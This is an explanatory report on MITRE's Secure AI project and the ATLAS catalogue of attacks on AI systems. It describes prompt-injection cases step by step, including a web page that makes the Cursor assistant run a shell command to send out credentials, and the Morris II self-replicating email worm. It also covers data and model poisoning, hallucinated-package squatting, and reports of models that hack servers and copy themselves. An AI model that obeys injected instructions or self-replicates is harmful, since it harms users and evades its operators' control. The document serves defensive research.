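# The Secure AI project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense

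## What the Secure AI project is and who runs it

Secure AI is a research project on attacks against artificial intelligence systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (the Center) started it in June 2024. The American non-profit MITRE runs the Center, a cybersecurity research programme funded by member companies. Most of the project's work goes into MITRE ATLAS, a free public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, cases where those methods appeared, and measures that can stop them. The project also opened a channel for organisations to share reports of AI incidents. A second phase, which ended in spring 2026, added material on AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools and accounts with little human direction.

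MITRE runs research centres for the US government and maintains several resources that the wider security industry relies on. One is the CVE list, a register of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities, which MITRE operates for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. MITRE Engenuity, a foundation through which MITRE worked with private industry, launched the Center in November 2019 with 13 founding members, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Security professionals had asked for a non-commercial body to look after the public resources they depended on, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE Engenuity Center for Threat-Informed Defense improves cyber defense at scale*. MITRE now operates the Center directly. It has 27 members and 53 published projects, according to the Center's *Our Mission*.

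### Threat-informed defense

The Center defines threat-informed defense as the systematic use of "a deep understanding of adversary tradecraft and technology" to improve defences. This means a security team chooses and tests its defences according to what attackers actually do. Security teams have often relied instead on indicators of compromise, which are traces left by a particular attack, such as a server's address or a malicious file's fingerprint. An attacker can switch servers quickly but will find it much harder to change how they work, so a defence aimed at behaviour stays useful for longer.

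The Center divides the work into intelligence about attackers, defensive measures based on that intelligence, and tests in which defenders attack their own systems as a real attacker would. It presents this work as an addition to routine security, such as patching, which organisations still have to do.

This approach needs a shared record of attacker behaviour. For ordinary computer systems, that record is MITRE ATT&CK, which collects publicly reported behaviour and advice on detecting and countering it. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who then led ATLAS and the Center respectively, present ATT&CK as a model of how a catalogue becomes influential: US agencies, including the FBI, now use its terms in their threat advisories.

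### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, follows the design of ATT&CK and has four main kinds of entry.

A *tactic* is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. In Initial Access, for instance, the attacker tries to get a first foothold in the AI system. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's official data file, contains 16 tactics, of which 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access concerns how much of a model the attacker can reach. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that this is a separate tactic because someone who can only query a public service is in a very different position from someone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model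 and developing the attack on it. An attacker can do some of this offline, where the victim has little chance of interfering.

A *technique* is a way of reaching a tactic's goal. In LLM Prompt Injection, for example, the attacker places text in a language model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. ATLAS divides many techniques into more specific sub-techniques, such as direct and indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text as a user of the model. In an indirect injection, the model reads the text from a website or database during its normal work, and the person using the model may be the victim.

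A *mitigation* is a measure that can stop a technique from succeeding. For example, the Generative AI Guidelines entry describes controls, placed between the user's input and the model, that steer the model towards the outputs its operator wants.

A *case study* is the record of a real attack or a realistic exercise, broken into steps that the ATLAS team matches to techniques. Liaghati and Baker present one involving the Shanghai tax authority. Two people in China got photographs from the black market and turned them into crude videos of a head turning and the eyes and mouth opening and closing. They altered a cheap mobile phone to feed these videos to a face-recognition check. The check accepted the faces, and the pair registered accounts in the tax system. They then sent invoices from a fake company and stole $77 million.

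### ATLAS before the project

ATLAS is several years older than Secure AI. Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch, released its forerunner, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, on 22 October 2020. In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft justified the matrix by citing a notable rise in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over the preceding four years, and complained that many businesses had not looked at the security of their own systems.

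MITRE renamed the matrix ATLAS with version 2.0 in 2021. Christina Liaghati told Eidson, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, that it needed a stronger name if more people were to adopt it. The public website opened that June. In its release note, MITRE (2021) counted 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. By August 2026 the catalogue had grown to 170 techniques and sub-techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies, according to EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). There are again 16 tactics, but the list has changed since 2021. In the data file, the current entry for Lateral Movement, the stage at which an attacker moves from one system to the next, is dated October 2025.

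Generative AI also entered the catalogue before the project existed. On 6 November 2023 MITRE (2023) announced an update, made with Microsoft, that covered systems built on large language models such as ChatGPT. It rested on incidents that users or security researchers had discovered that year, and MITRE described three of them:

- In the ChatGPT plugin leak, a malicious website that ChatGPT read through a plugin could take control of the chat session and extract the conversation's history. This was an indirect prompt injection.
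- In PoisonGPT, researchers altered a trained language model so that it returned false facts, then uploaded it to the largest public model hub. Anyone who downloaded it risked spreading the falsehoods.
- MathGPT was an app that used the model GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions. Through prompt injection, an outsider could get at the host system's settings and the app's GPT-3 access key, and so could have run up charges on its account. The weaknesses have since gone, after the discoverer disclosed them.

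The ATLAS entry on prompt injection dates from 25 October 2023, more than seven months before Secure AI began. Secure AI therefore inherited a working catalogue with a first set of generative AI entries, and its contribution should be measured from that starting point. It also joined a wider group of contributors. Liaghati and Baker report that more than 150 organisations are engaged in ATLAS, several times the Center's whole membership.

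### The launch and the four aims

The Center launched Secure AI on 11 June 2024. In the announcement the following month, Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, called it the Center's most collaborative project to date. Sundar, the Center's director of research and development, set out four aims:

- expand ATLAS through "incident sharing metrics and mechanisms";
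- write new case studies about weaknesses in systems that industry uses, generative AI included;
- describe new mitigations, based on documented AI incidents;
- bring the contents of ATLAS into line with the current version of ATT&CK.

Three of these depend on information about incidents. A case study needs an event to describe, and Sundar wanted the mitigations to come from documented events too. The announcement therefore included a call for companies that would contribute expertise and funding, and for "data contributors" who would share what they knew about AI incidents.

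By the end of September 2024, the project had published new case studies, techniques and mitigations and opened its incident-sharing site. A second programme began in 2025. According to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, the Center has since committed to Secure AI as "an enduring effort", and some of the work continues as Secure AI 2026.

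### How the work gets done and who pays for it

The Center and MITRE's ATLAS team carry out the project with the participating members. Members propose research ideas and choose which projects to join. According to the Center's *Get Involved*, they pay membership dues and also fund the research projects, and their own specialists take part in the work. Because several companies split the cost, each gets more research than its own contribution would buy. The Center publishes every project under an open-source licence, so a company that paid nothing can use the results on the same terms.

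The Center has three membership levels. Research Partners contribute the most and get a seat on the advisory council, while Research Sponsors form the largest group. Non-profit participants join by invitation only. The Center's *Secure AI v1.0* lists them separately from the "funding research participants", so not every listed participant provides funding.

The Center describes itself as privately funded, MITRE's press release of October 2024 uses the same words, and Liaghati and Baker list "non-governmental" among the features of its membership. CrowdStrike, a security company that took part in both phases, called the Center "publicly funded" in its post about the project, an understandable mistake because MITRE's other research centres run on federal money.

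Although the Center is privately funded, its *2025 Impact Report* mentions an Australian government sponsor that paid for local extensions of projects other than Secure AI, namely the Center's mappings and rankings of ATT&CK techniques. The Center also accepts charitable donations. The published membership terms don't include prices, and the announcements of Secure AI don't include its budget.

### The participants in 2024 and 2026

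The project's announcements give slightly different lists of partners. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, named 15 on 30 September 2024. MITRE's press release two days later added the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, making 16. Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, also counted 16 member organisations behind the 2024 programme.

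For the second phase, Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies, but the *2025 Impact Report* mentions 17 members, "including all 10 Research Partners". Those ten can be identified from the report's list of advisers, and nine of them are among the 16. The tenth, Bank of America, is probably the seventeenth participant, although the Center has not said so explicitly.

| Phase | Participants |
|---|---|
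| Both | AttackIQ, Booz Allen Hamilton, Citigroup, CrowdStrike, Fujitsu, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Standard Chartered, Verizon Business |
| 2024 only | BlueRock, Cato Networks, Cloud Security Alliance, FS-ISAC, HiddenLayer, Intel |
| Second phase only | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens, Sopra Steria |

Between the two phases, ten organisations stayed, six left and six joined. The Center has given no reasons for the changes. The number of banks rose from three to five, or six counting Bank of America. Both non-profits left, the Cloud Security Alliance and FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats. HiddenLayer, which specialises in the security of AI models, also left. Microsoft is the only large developer of AI models to appear in both phases, and neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

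### Members with something to sell

Several participants make money from the problem the project describes. CrowdStrike's post about Secure AI also praises the company's Falcon security platform and ends with an offer of a free trial. HiddenLayer sells software that protects AI models, and its investors include the venture arms of Microsoft and Booz Allen Hamilton, two fellow participants. The threats the project highlighted in 2024 included malware hidden in a model's parameters, with an example from HiddenLayer's researchers. There is also movement of staff between the Center and its members. Jon Baker, who directed the Center when Secure AI began, was a vice president at AttackIQ, a member in both phases, by the time of the *2025 Impact Report*.

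Membership brings commercial advantages. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers participants early access to results, joint webinars and podcasts, and a badge for their marketing. Another of its projects matched Intel's hardware security features to ATT&CK techniques. In the Center's *2024 Impact Report* (2024), an Intel executive called that work "a priority for Intel's commercial product launch".

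The worry is that a security vendor has a reason to push for entries about attacks its products already stop. A product is easier to sell when it covers a threat listed in a catalogue that customers consult.

Security vendors see attacks that hardly anyone else sees, and CrowdStrike gave the project anonymised information about real attacks. Without such contributors, the catalogue would be less complete. The banks and the hospital operator in the group buy security products and have no obvious interest in paying for research into imaginary threats. The results are free to everyone, so a vendor's competitors can also use them and can object if an entry looks like an advertisement.

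That answer works better for the entries ATLAS publishes than for how they are chosen. A reader can follow the references behind a case study and judge whether the attack happened as described, but can't tell which proposals the members turned down or how much weight a paying member's suggestion got compared with an outsider's.

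## How attacks on generative AI became ATLAS entries in 2024

In autumn 2024 the first phase of Secure AI added four case studies to ATLAS, along with techniques drawn from them and a set of mitigations. Only one case, the ShadowRay campaign, was a real attack. Researchers staged the other three to show that an attack could work. The case about invented software packages shows most clearly how an attack becomes ATLAS entries.

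### An invented software package

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public repositories such as Python's PyPI. Almost anyone can publish a package there under an unused name. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, an error known as a hallucination. An attacker who learns the invented name can publish malware under it and wait for people to install it on the model's recommendation.

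Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, tested the idea on ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. In *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, Lanyado (2023) describes asking ChatGPT popular programming questions from the forum Stack Overflow. ChatGPT recommended at least one unpublished package in response to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, and more than 80 of 227 about Python. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of the invented names, and ChatGPT recommended it to a simulated victim who asked a similar question.

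In March 2024, Lanyado published a larger study, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, which put 47,803 questions about five programming languages to four models. GPT-3.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 22.2%, followed by GPT-4 at 24.2%, Cohere's Coral at 29.1% and Google's Gemini Pro at 64.5%. The attack also works only if a model repeats its mistake, so Lanyado picked 20 questions that had produced an invented package and asked each model each question 100 times. The repetition rates ranged from 13.6% to 24.2%. All four models had 215 invented package names in common.

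One of the invented names was "huggingface-cli", after Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months, using a second dummy package to estimate how many came from automated scanners. People did install the package, but the downloads don't establish that a model sent them to it, because Hugging Face's real command-line tool comes in a package with a different name and a programmer could guess wrong unaided. Lanyado also found the fake package in the repositories of several large companies, including in the installation instructions for an Alibaba research project, and anyone who copied those instructions added to the total.

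### From the case to techniques and mitigations

ATLAS classes the case as an exercise and divides it into six steps. Each belongs to a tactic, as PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Package Hallucination*, an unofficial copy of the record, shows:

1. AI Model Access: the attacker gets access to ChatGPT.
2. Discovery: the attacker asks for software packages and checks which of them don't exist.
3. Resource Development: the attacker publishes a malicious package under one of the invented names.
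4. Initial Access: a user asks a similar question, gets the same name and downloads the package.
5. Execution: the malicious code runs on the user's computer.
6. Impact: the user or the user's employer suffers the harm.

Lanyado carried out the first three steps with an empty package and observed the downloads in the fourth. The last two steps would have followed if the package had contained malware, although the 2023 study did simulate an installation.

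The second and third steps led to two new techniques, Discover LLM Hallucinations and Publish Hallucinated Entities. The evidence for both comes from software packages, but their definitions are broader. In a copy of the 2024 ATLAS data kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, the definitions also cover invented web addresses, company names and email addresses. A defender can therefore apply the techniques to attacks that don't involve programming.

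MISP's copy links none of the 2024 mitigations to either technique, and PromptRiskDB still lists no defence against Publish Hallucinated Entities. PromptRiskDB gives that technique's maturity as "demonstrated", which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as having worked in a red-team exercise or a realistic demonstration.

Defences appear later in the attack, when the user is about to install a package. For the technique Malicious Package, PromptRiskDB lists five, including code signing and limits on which software libraries a system may load. Code signing is a poor fit here because it proves that nobody has changed a package since its author signed it, and an attacker can sign their own malware. Lanyado's second study points to a better defence at the publishing stage. The repository for Microsoft's .NET platform reserves name prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google", so an outsider could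 not have registered many of the .NET names the models invented.

### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work over many computers. In late 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities to its developer, Anyscale, which fixed four of them. The fifth involved the Jobs API, the interface through which users submit work. The API didn't check who was submitting work, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run programs on the machines.

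Anyscale disputed that this was a flaw. Ray exists to run whatever code it receives, and its documentation tells users to keep it inside a protected network. The CVE list therefore marks the vulnerability as disputed, and many security scanners skip disputed entries. Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks, also found that an official deployment guide encouraged users to open Ray's dashboard to every network interface.

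In March 2024 Oligo reported hundreds of compromised clusters (groups of linked computers). The attackers had mined cryptocurrency on them and stolen password hashes. The machines also held database credentials and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and Stripe accounts. The oldest trace dated from 5 September 2023, which is the basis for the "seven months" in accounts of the case.

Those accounts also give a figure of about $1 billion, whose meaning changed as it was repeated. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. It noted that renting a single machine from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year, but didn't publish the full calculation. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate was of the value of equipment within the attackers' reach, and The Record's *Thousands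 of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* reported it that way. Colter and colleagues called it a "user cost" of almost $1 billion, CrowdStrike repeated this, and by December 2024 Liaghati and Baker were presenting a "financial impact over $1 Billion", although nobody in this chain had measured the victims' losses.

CrowdStrike also called the vulnerability "previously unknown". That may be true of the first weeks, because the oldest trace predates the public disclosure. But for most of the campaign the flaw was public, and many defenders ignored it because of the dispute.

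ShadowRay is also the case with the least to do with generative AI. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) describes the campaign with ten techniques from the catalogue for ordinary computer systems, such as exploiting a public-facing application and hijacking computing power. It was an AI case because of its target, which had expensive processors and access to models and data.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that new attackers were using the same flaw to build a network of hijacked machines that spread by itself from one Ray cluster to another. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, so the number of real targets is lower.

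Three days after that report, Anyscale announced that Ray could now require a secret token with every request. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that the open-source version had never enforced authentication. The new check is off by default, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*, and Ray's *Security* still tells users to isolate their clusters by other means.

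In December 2025 a new CVE entry treated Ray's open default as a vulnerability in its own right. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE programme withdrew the entry at MITRE's request because the default was consistent with Anyscale's security model and the entry conflicted with the one from 2023. In May 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an advisory that cites the ATLAS case study, still listed no solution for the original flaw. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies three days to fix a separate Ray vulnerability that attackers were exploiting, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). A developer running Ray could be attacked through this second flaw, which Ray 2.52.0 fixes, by visiting a malicious website.

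### The Morris II worm

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II to show that text can spread between AI email assistants the way a computer worm spreads between machines. They targeted an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before writing a reply, such an assistant searches stored emails and adds the relevant ones to the language model's input.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes three parts of the malicious prompt. A jailbreak, which is text meant to override the model's restrictions, gives the attacker's instructions priority. An instruction to copy the prompt into the model's output spreads it, and a payload does the harm, such as leaking personal data. The attack starts when an assistant stores an email containing the prompt. When the assistant later retrieves that email while drafting a message, the model follows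 the prompt. The new message carries private information and the prompt to another person, whose assistant also stores it.

The researchers tested the worm in a controlled setup with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Liaghati and Baker stress that the worm needs no action from the user, but this is true only where the application stores, retrieves and processes incoming mail automatically. The experiment showed that such a worm is feasible, but the 2026 analysis doesn't present it as seen on public email systems.

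In 2024 the project wrote the technique LLM Prompt Self-Replication for this behaviour. It covers a prompt that copies itself, so it doesn't describe more recent AI worms, in which a model copies itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), several models broke into a vulnerable server and installed a complete working copy of themselves there, and the copies then attacked new targets. The freely downloadable model Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on consumer hardware, did as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a proof-of-concept worm around an agent that finds and exploits vulnerabilities and replicates itself.

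### Split-view data poisoning

The fourth case study comes from research by Carlini and others on the huge datasets used to train AI models. Publishers of these datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images or texts themselves, and users download the contents later. Some of the listed domains expire in the meantime, and an attacker can buy one and put different material at the old address. Anyone who then downloads from that address gets different content from what the list's compiler saw. The attacker needs no access to the dataset or to the company training the model.

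This was a demonstration by researchers. ATLAS has since added another poisoning case, which the security company Trend Micro submitted, involving container registries, where organisations store packaged software and sometimes AI models. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 registries open to the internet, 70% of which let outsiders write to them. An attacker could directly change what is stored there, so an open registry needs access control, while a dataset of web addresses needs a check on the downloaded contents.

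### The new techniques

Colter and colleagues named four new techniques in September 2024. Liaghati and Baker listed eleven that December.

| Technique | What the attacker does | In the September list |
|---|---|---|
| Discover LLM Hallucinations | Finds names that a model invents | Yes |
| Publish Hallucinated Entities | Registers an invented name and puts something harmful behind it | Yes |
| Acquire Infrastructure: Domains | Obtains web domains, including expired ones in a dataset | Yes |
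| Erode Dataset Integrity | Corrupts part of a dataset so that users trust it less and waste effort on corrections | Yes, as "Erode Database Integrity" |
| User Execution: Malicious Package | Gets a user to install a harmful package | No |
| LLM Prompt Self-Replication | Makes a model copy the attacker's prompt into its output | No |
| Publish Poisoned ML Model | Uploads a tampered model to a public site | No |
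| Discover AI Model Outputs | Finds outputs not intended for users, such as scores in a log | No |
| Acquire Infrastructure: Physical Countermeasures | Obtains objects that confuse a model or its sensors, such as patterned stickers or laser pointers | No |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Hardware | Interferes with the supply of the hardware that models run on | No |
| AI Model Inference API Access | Reaches a model through its normal query interface | No |

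"Database" was probably a slip, since the definition is about datasets. CrowdStrike copied the word. The last two techniques in the table weren't new either, which leaves nine new ones. MISP's record of the changes shows that ATLAS already had those two as "GPU Hardware" and "ML Model Inference API Access", and the update renamed and extended them.

### What the members contributed

Colter and colleagues credit individual members with work on four further threats and one mitigation. Booz Allen Hamilton collected material on membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In a related example, researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 pieces of ChatGPT's training data, some of which contained personal information. They used membership inference to separate memorised text from text the model had made up.

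Standard Chartered pointed out that an attacker who can modify a model's weights can remove its safety training. Verizon contributed the example of a social media user who regularly publishes jailbreaks for the newest models. HiddenLayer's researchers had hidden ransomware in ResNet18, an open-source image-recognition model, and made the ransomware run automatically.

None of this work led to a technique in the September list. Booz Allen Hamilton and Verizon illustrated techniques already in ATLAS, which helps readers understand those entries but doesn't widen the range of attacks covered. Intel contributed on the defensive side, arguing for the importance of logging.

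### The six mitigations

Three of the mitigations from 2024 act on a model's behaviour. *Generative AI Model Alignment* applies during training. Fine-tuning a model for a new purpose can remove its built-in safety mechanisms, so the organisation also trains it to follow safety and security policies, for example with human feedback on its answers. *Generative AI Guidelines* are instructions the operator adds to each user's prompt or places in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's input. *Generative AI Guardrails* are separate checks on the model's inputs and outputs. They can be simple filters and rules, or a second AI model that judges whether an answer is safe. Colter and colleagues place guardrails "within a GenAI model's structure", but the definition in MISP's copy puts them outside the model, so a company can use them with a model it can't retrain.

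The other three involve keeping records. An *AI Bill of Materials* lists everything that went into an AI system, such as datasets and pre-trained models, so that its owner can quickly check whether a newly reported flaw affects it. *Maintain AI Dataset Provenance* means recording where a dataset came from and every change to it. This would help against split-view poisoning if the record included a digital fingerprint of each original file, because a replaced file would not match its fingerprint. *AI Telemetry Logging* records the inputs and outputs of a model in use so that security staff can look for signs of an attack.

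These categories are broad, and ATLAS doesn't rate their effectiveness. A company that wants to stop its model from leaking private data will find alignment, guidelines and guardrails all listed against LLM Data Leakage, with no guidance on choosing among them. MISP's copy links alignment and guidelines to the same five techniques, and guardrails to those five and one more. Every link is labelled "almost-certain", so the labels can't be used to compare the options either.

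The mitigations are deliberately broad. Colter and colleagues define them as "security concepts and classes of technologies" that can prevent a technique from succeeding, and MITRE ATT&CK defines its own mitigations in nearly the same words. A class of defence stays relevant when products change. There is also good reason not to rank products in a catalogue that security vendors help to pay for. The mitigations are adequate as a list of options to consider.

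The part of the definition about prevention is harder to defend. Logging helps a company notice an attack and limit the damage, but it doesn't block anything. Guidelines can fail too. In Lanyado's second study, the software that passed the questions to the models also told them to admit when they didn't know an answer, which is a guideline in the ATLAS sense, but all four models still invented packages. GPT-3.5's rate was lower than in the first study, 22.2% against almost 30%, but the questions and programming languages had also changed, so the instruction may not have caused the drop.

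The mitigations were also at an early stage. Liaghati and Baker describe the October 2024 version as an update to a 2023 draft, and SANS, a security training organisation, called the mitigations a "beta set". In September 2025 MITRE ATLAS began to grade the evidence behind each technique, but it announced no grade for mitigations. A similar label showing whether anyone had tested a mitigation against the technique would answer most of the objection without requiring ATLAS to compare products.

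## How AI incidents are shared and ATLAS is aligned with ATT&CK

Three of the four case studies from 2024 came from researchers who published their own experiments. A company that suffers a real attack has much less reason to publicise it. The AI Incident Sharing initiative, which MITRE announced on 2 October 2024, gives such a company a private way to report the attack. MITRE removes the identifying details and passes the rest to a restricted group of organisations.

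### From a report to its readers

Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, which opened in September 2024. MITRE wants reports of accidents, such as a chatbot disclosing customer data without being attacked, as well as reports of attacks. Liaghati and Baker also invited companies to report successful red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

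Colter and colleagues list the information that helps other defenders most:

- the affected AI components, such as a model or a dataset;
- the affected system and its users;
- the attacker;
- how the organisation detected the incident.

Few fields on the form are required. Liaghati explains in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* that MITRE kept the number low to make reporting easier.

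The organisation hands over its data under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE keeps the data in a protected database. Anonymised versions go to a "community of trusted contributors". MITRE considers organisations that report incidents for membership of that community but doesn't guarantee them a place, and the launch announcement gives no criteria for the decision.

Liaghati and Baker also described dashboards that would show trends across many reports. In December 2024 these were still "notional", and MITRE was looking for organisations to test the submission system.

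### The comparison with CVE and ASIAS

Colter and colleagues compare the initiative with the CVE list and Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), two services that MITRE already operates. ASIAS is a database through which the aviation industry shares safety data to find and prevent hazards.

CVE gives each disclosed flaw a number so that a software maker and its customers know they mean the same flaw. As with the AI initiative, MITRE collects reports from a whole industry without selling a competing product. But CVE entries are public and describe flaws in products, whereas an AI incident report describes an event at one organisation and is shared only with selected readers. Some AI incidents also involve no flaw that a supplier could simply fix. Prompt injection, for example, works because a language model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text, and no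 single patch changes that. At the end of 2024, MITRE was still working with the CVE board to clarify which AI weaknesses belong on the CVE list.

ASIAS is the closer match, because its participants also pool sensitive information in confidence. Airlines supply data from routine flights as well as reports of problems, so analysts can work out how often something goes wrong. The AI initiative collects only reports of problems, which aren't enough to work out a rate. Ten reports of chatbots leaking data would be much more alarming if a hundred companies ran such chatbots than if a hundred thousand did.

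Aviation also has fairly few operators, who answer to a common regulator, while companies that use AI come from every industry. Many AI incidents involve an attacker, who could learn from a detailed report, so MITRE has to be careful about who reads it.

### Why a company would or would not report

A company normally sees only the attacks on its own systems. Liaghati told IT Brew that data from many organisations would help each of them decide which AI risks to deal with first. A company that reports an incident may get access to that data, and anonymity is supposed to protect its reputation.

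Sharing incident reports only within a closed group gives companies a reason to contribute, because a company could benefit from a public database without ever adding to it. But outsiders learn nothing from an incident until MITRE turns it into a public ATLAS entry.

The first contributors get almost nothing back, because the database holds little at the beginning. The reward for contributing is also uncertain, since MITRE may turn an organisation down. Under the terms in the launch announcement, members don't have to keep reporting, so a company could in principle submit one minor incident and then only read others' reports. Some companies also have other sources of threat information, such as FS-ISAC for banks.

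A company has to weigh this against the staff time and the legal review of the data-sharing agreement. Its lawyers may worry that a written account of a failure will turn up later in a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. Anonymity is also least reliable for the most interesting incidents. If only three companies run a certain kind of system, a reader in the same industry can guess which one had the accident. MITRE can remove more detail, but that makes the report less useful to its recipients. Liaghati and Baker were still asking companies in December 2024 what information they would want to receive.

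These obstacles are probably more serious than the length of the form, because a short form saves an engineer an hour but doesn't address the lawyers' objections.

### No published figures

MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents it has received, how many reports it has passed on or how large the trusted community is. Outsiders can't tell how much the initiative is used, or how many ATLAS case studies, if any, began as confidential reports.

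MITRE's initiative hasn't published the number of reports it has received, though a total would identify nobody and so wouldn't breach confidentiality. Public trackers of AI incidents do publish such figures. According to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database had compiled 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents by 2025, and a largely automated tracker run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was adding about 330 reports a month. Those trackers rely on incidents that are already public. MITRE's initiative was supposed to uncover the others, so even a modest number of reports could be valuable.

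The missing figures are needed to judge how common attacks are. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, again put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The small number of known incidents could mean that attackers seldom use the method or that victims seldom report it. A confidential database with many incident reports would help determine which explanation is right.

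### Whether the portal is still active

In May 2025 Sundar made faster incident sharing one of the four aims of the second phase. When Cunningham and Dotter presented the results a year later, they didn't mention the portal. They described new ways to submit material to ATLAS, but these are for proposing entries in the public catalogue, not for reporting incidents in confidence. They also described a first rapid public investigation of an incident.

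In the *2025 Impact Report*, which covers work published up to January 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense still invites readers to take part in the incident-sharing platform. This is the most recent sign of activity, and it is unconfirmed whether the platform was taking reports in late 2026.

Other organisations have meanwhile started to plan their own channels. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance intends to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They concern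 incidents in which an agent significantly oversteps its operator's controls without instruction from the operator or an attacker. MITRE's portal was open to reports of accidents, so it could have taken reports of these incidents too.

At the end of November 2026, a US presidential task force was still considering how AI developers and critical infrastructure providers should share incident information, according to THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). AI companies were meanwhile developing their own disclosure systems. So two years after its launch, MITRE's initiative had not become the accepted place to report an AI incident. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could set up a reporting regime. If reporting were compulsory, it would no longer depend on whether each company expects to benefit.

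### STIX as a common format

The project used the STIX 2.1 format for both the incident reports and the ATLAS catalogue. STIX represents threat information as objects and links. A technique and a mitigation are each objects, and a third object records that the mitigation works against the technique. A set of such objects in one file is called a bundle.

Incident reports use a data structure based on STIX, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Announces AI Incident Sharing Project* also notes. Many security teams already have software that reads STIX, so they could handle a report about a poisoned model with the tools they use for ordinary malware. ATLAS techniques are also STIX objects, so a report can in principle link directly to the technique the attacker used. An analyst could then count the reports that involve each technique.

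STIX 2.1 was a less obvious fit for incidents than for techniques because it has only a placeholder for an incident, so details such as the affected model need additional fields. A shared format also can't make up for missing information. If one company describes the attacker and another leaves that field blank, software can read both reports but can't compare the attackers.

### Viewing ATLAS and ATT&CK together

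In 2024 the project converted the ATLAS matrix to a STIX bundle that follows ATT&CK's data model, and combined it with version 15.1 of ATT&CK Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK that covers companies' computer systems. Defenders can load the combined data into the ATLAS Navigator, which displays techniques as a grid. They can then mark the techniques they are able to detect and see the gaps for AI systems and ordinary computers together.

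MITRE also links individual entries in the two catalogues. In the ATLAS data file, for example, the Reconnaissance tactic includes a reference to the matching ATT&CK tactic, which a program can follow.

An attack on the coding assistant Cursor shows why a defender might need both. Researchers at Backslash Security built a tool that lets Cursor read web pages, as PromptRiskDB records in its copy of the ATLAS case. The attack runs as follows:

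1. The attacker places a malicious prompt on a web page.
2. A user asks Cursor to read the page, and the prompt enters the model's input.
3. The prompt instructs Cursor to run a shell command, which is a text command to the computer's operating system.
4. The command sends the attacker the configuration files of the user's AI agent, which contain credentials.

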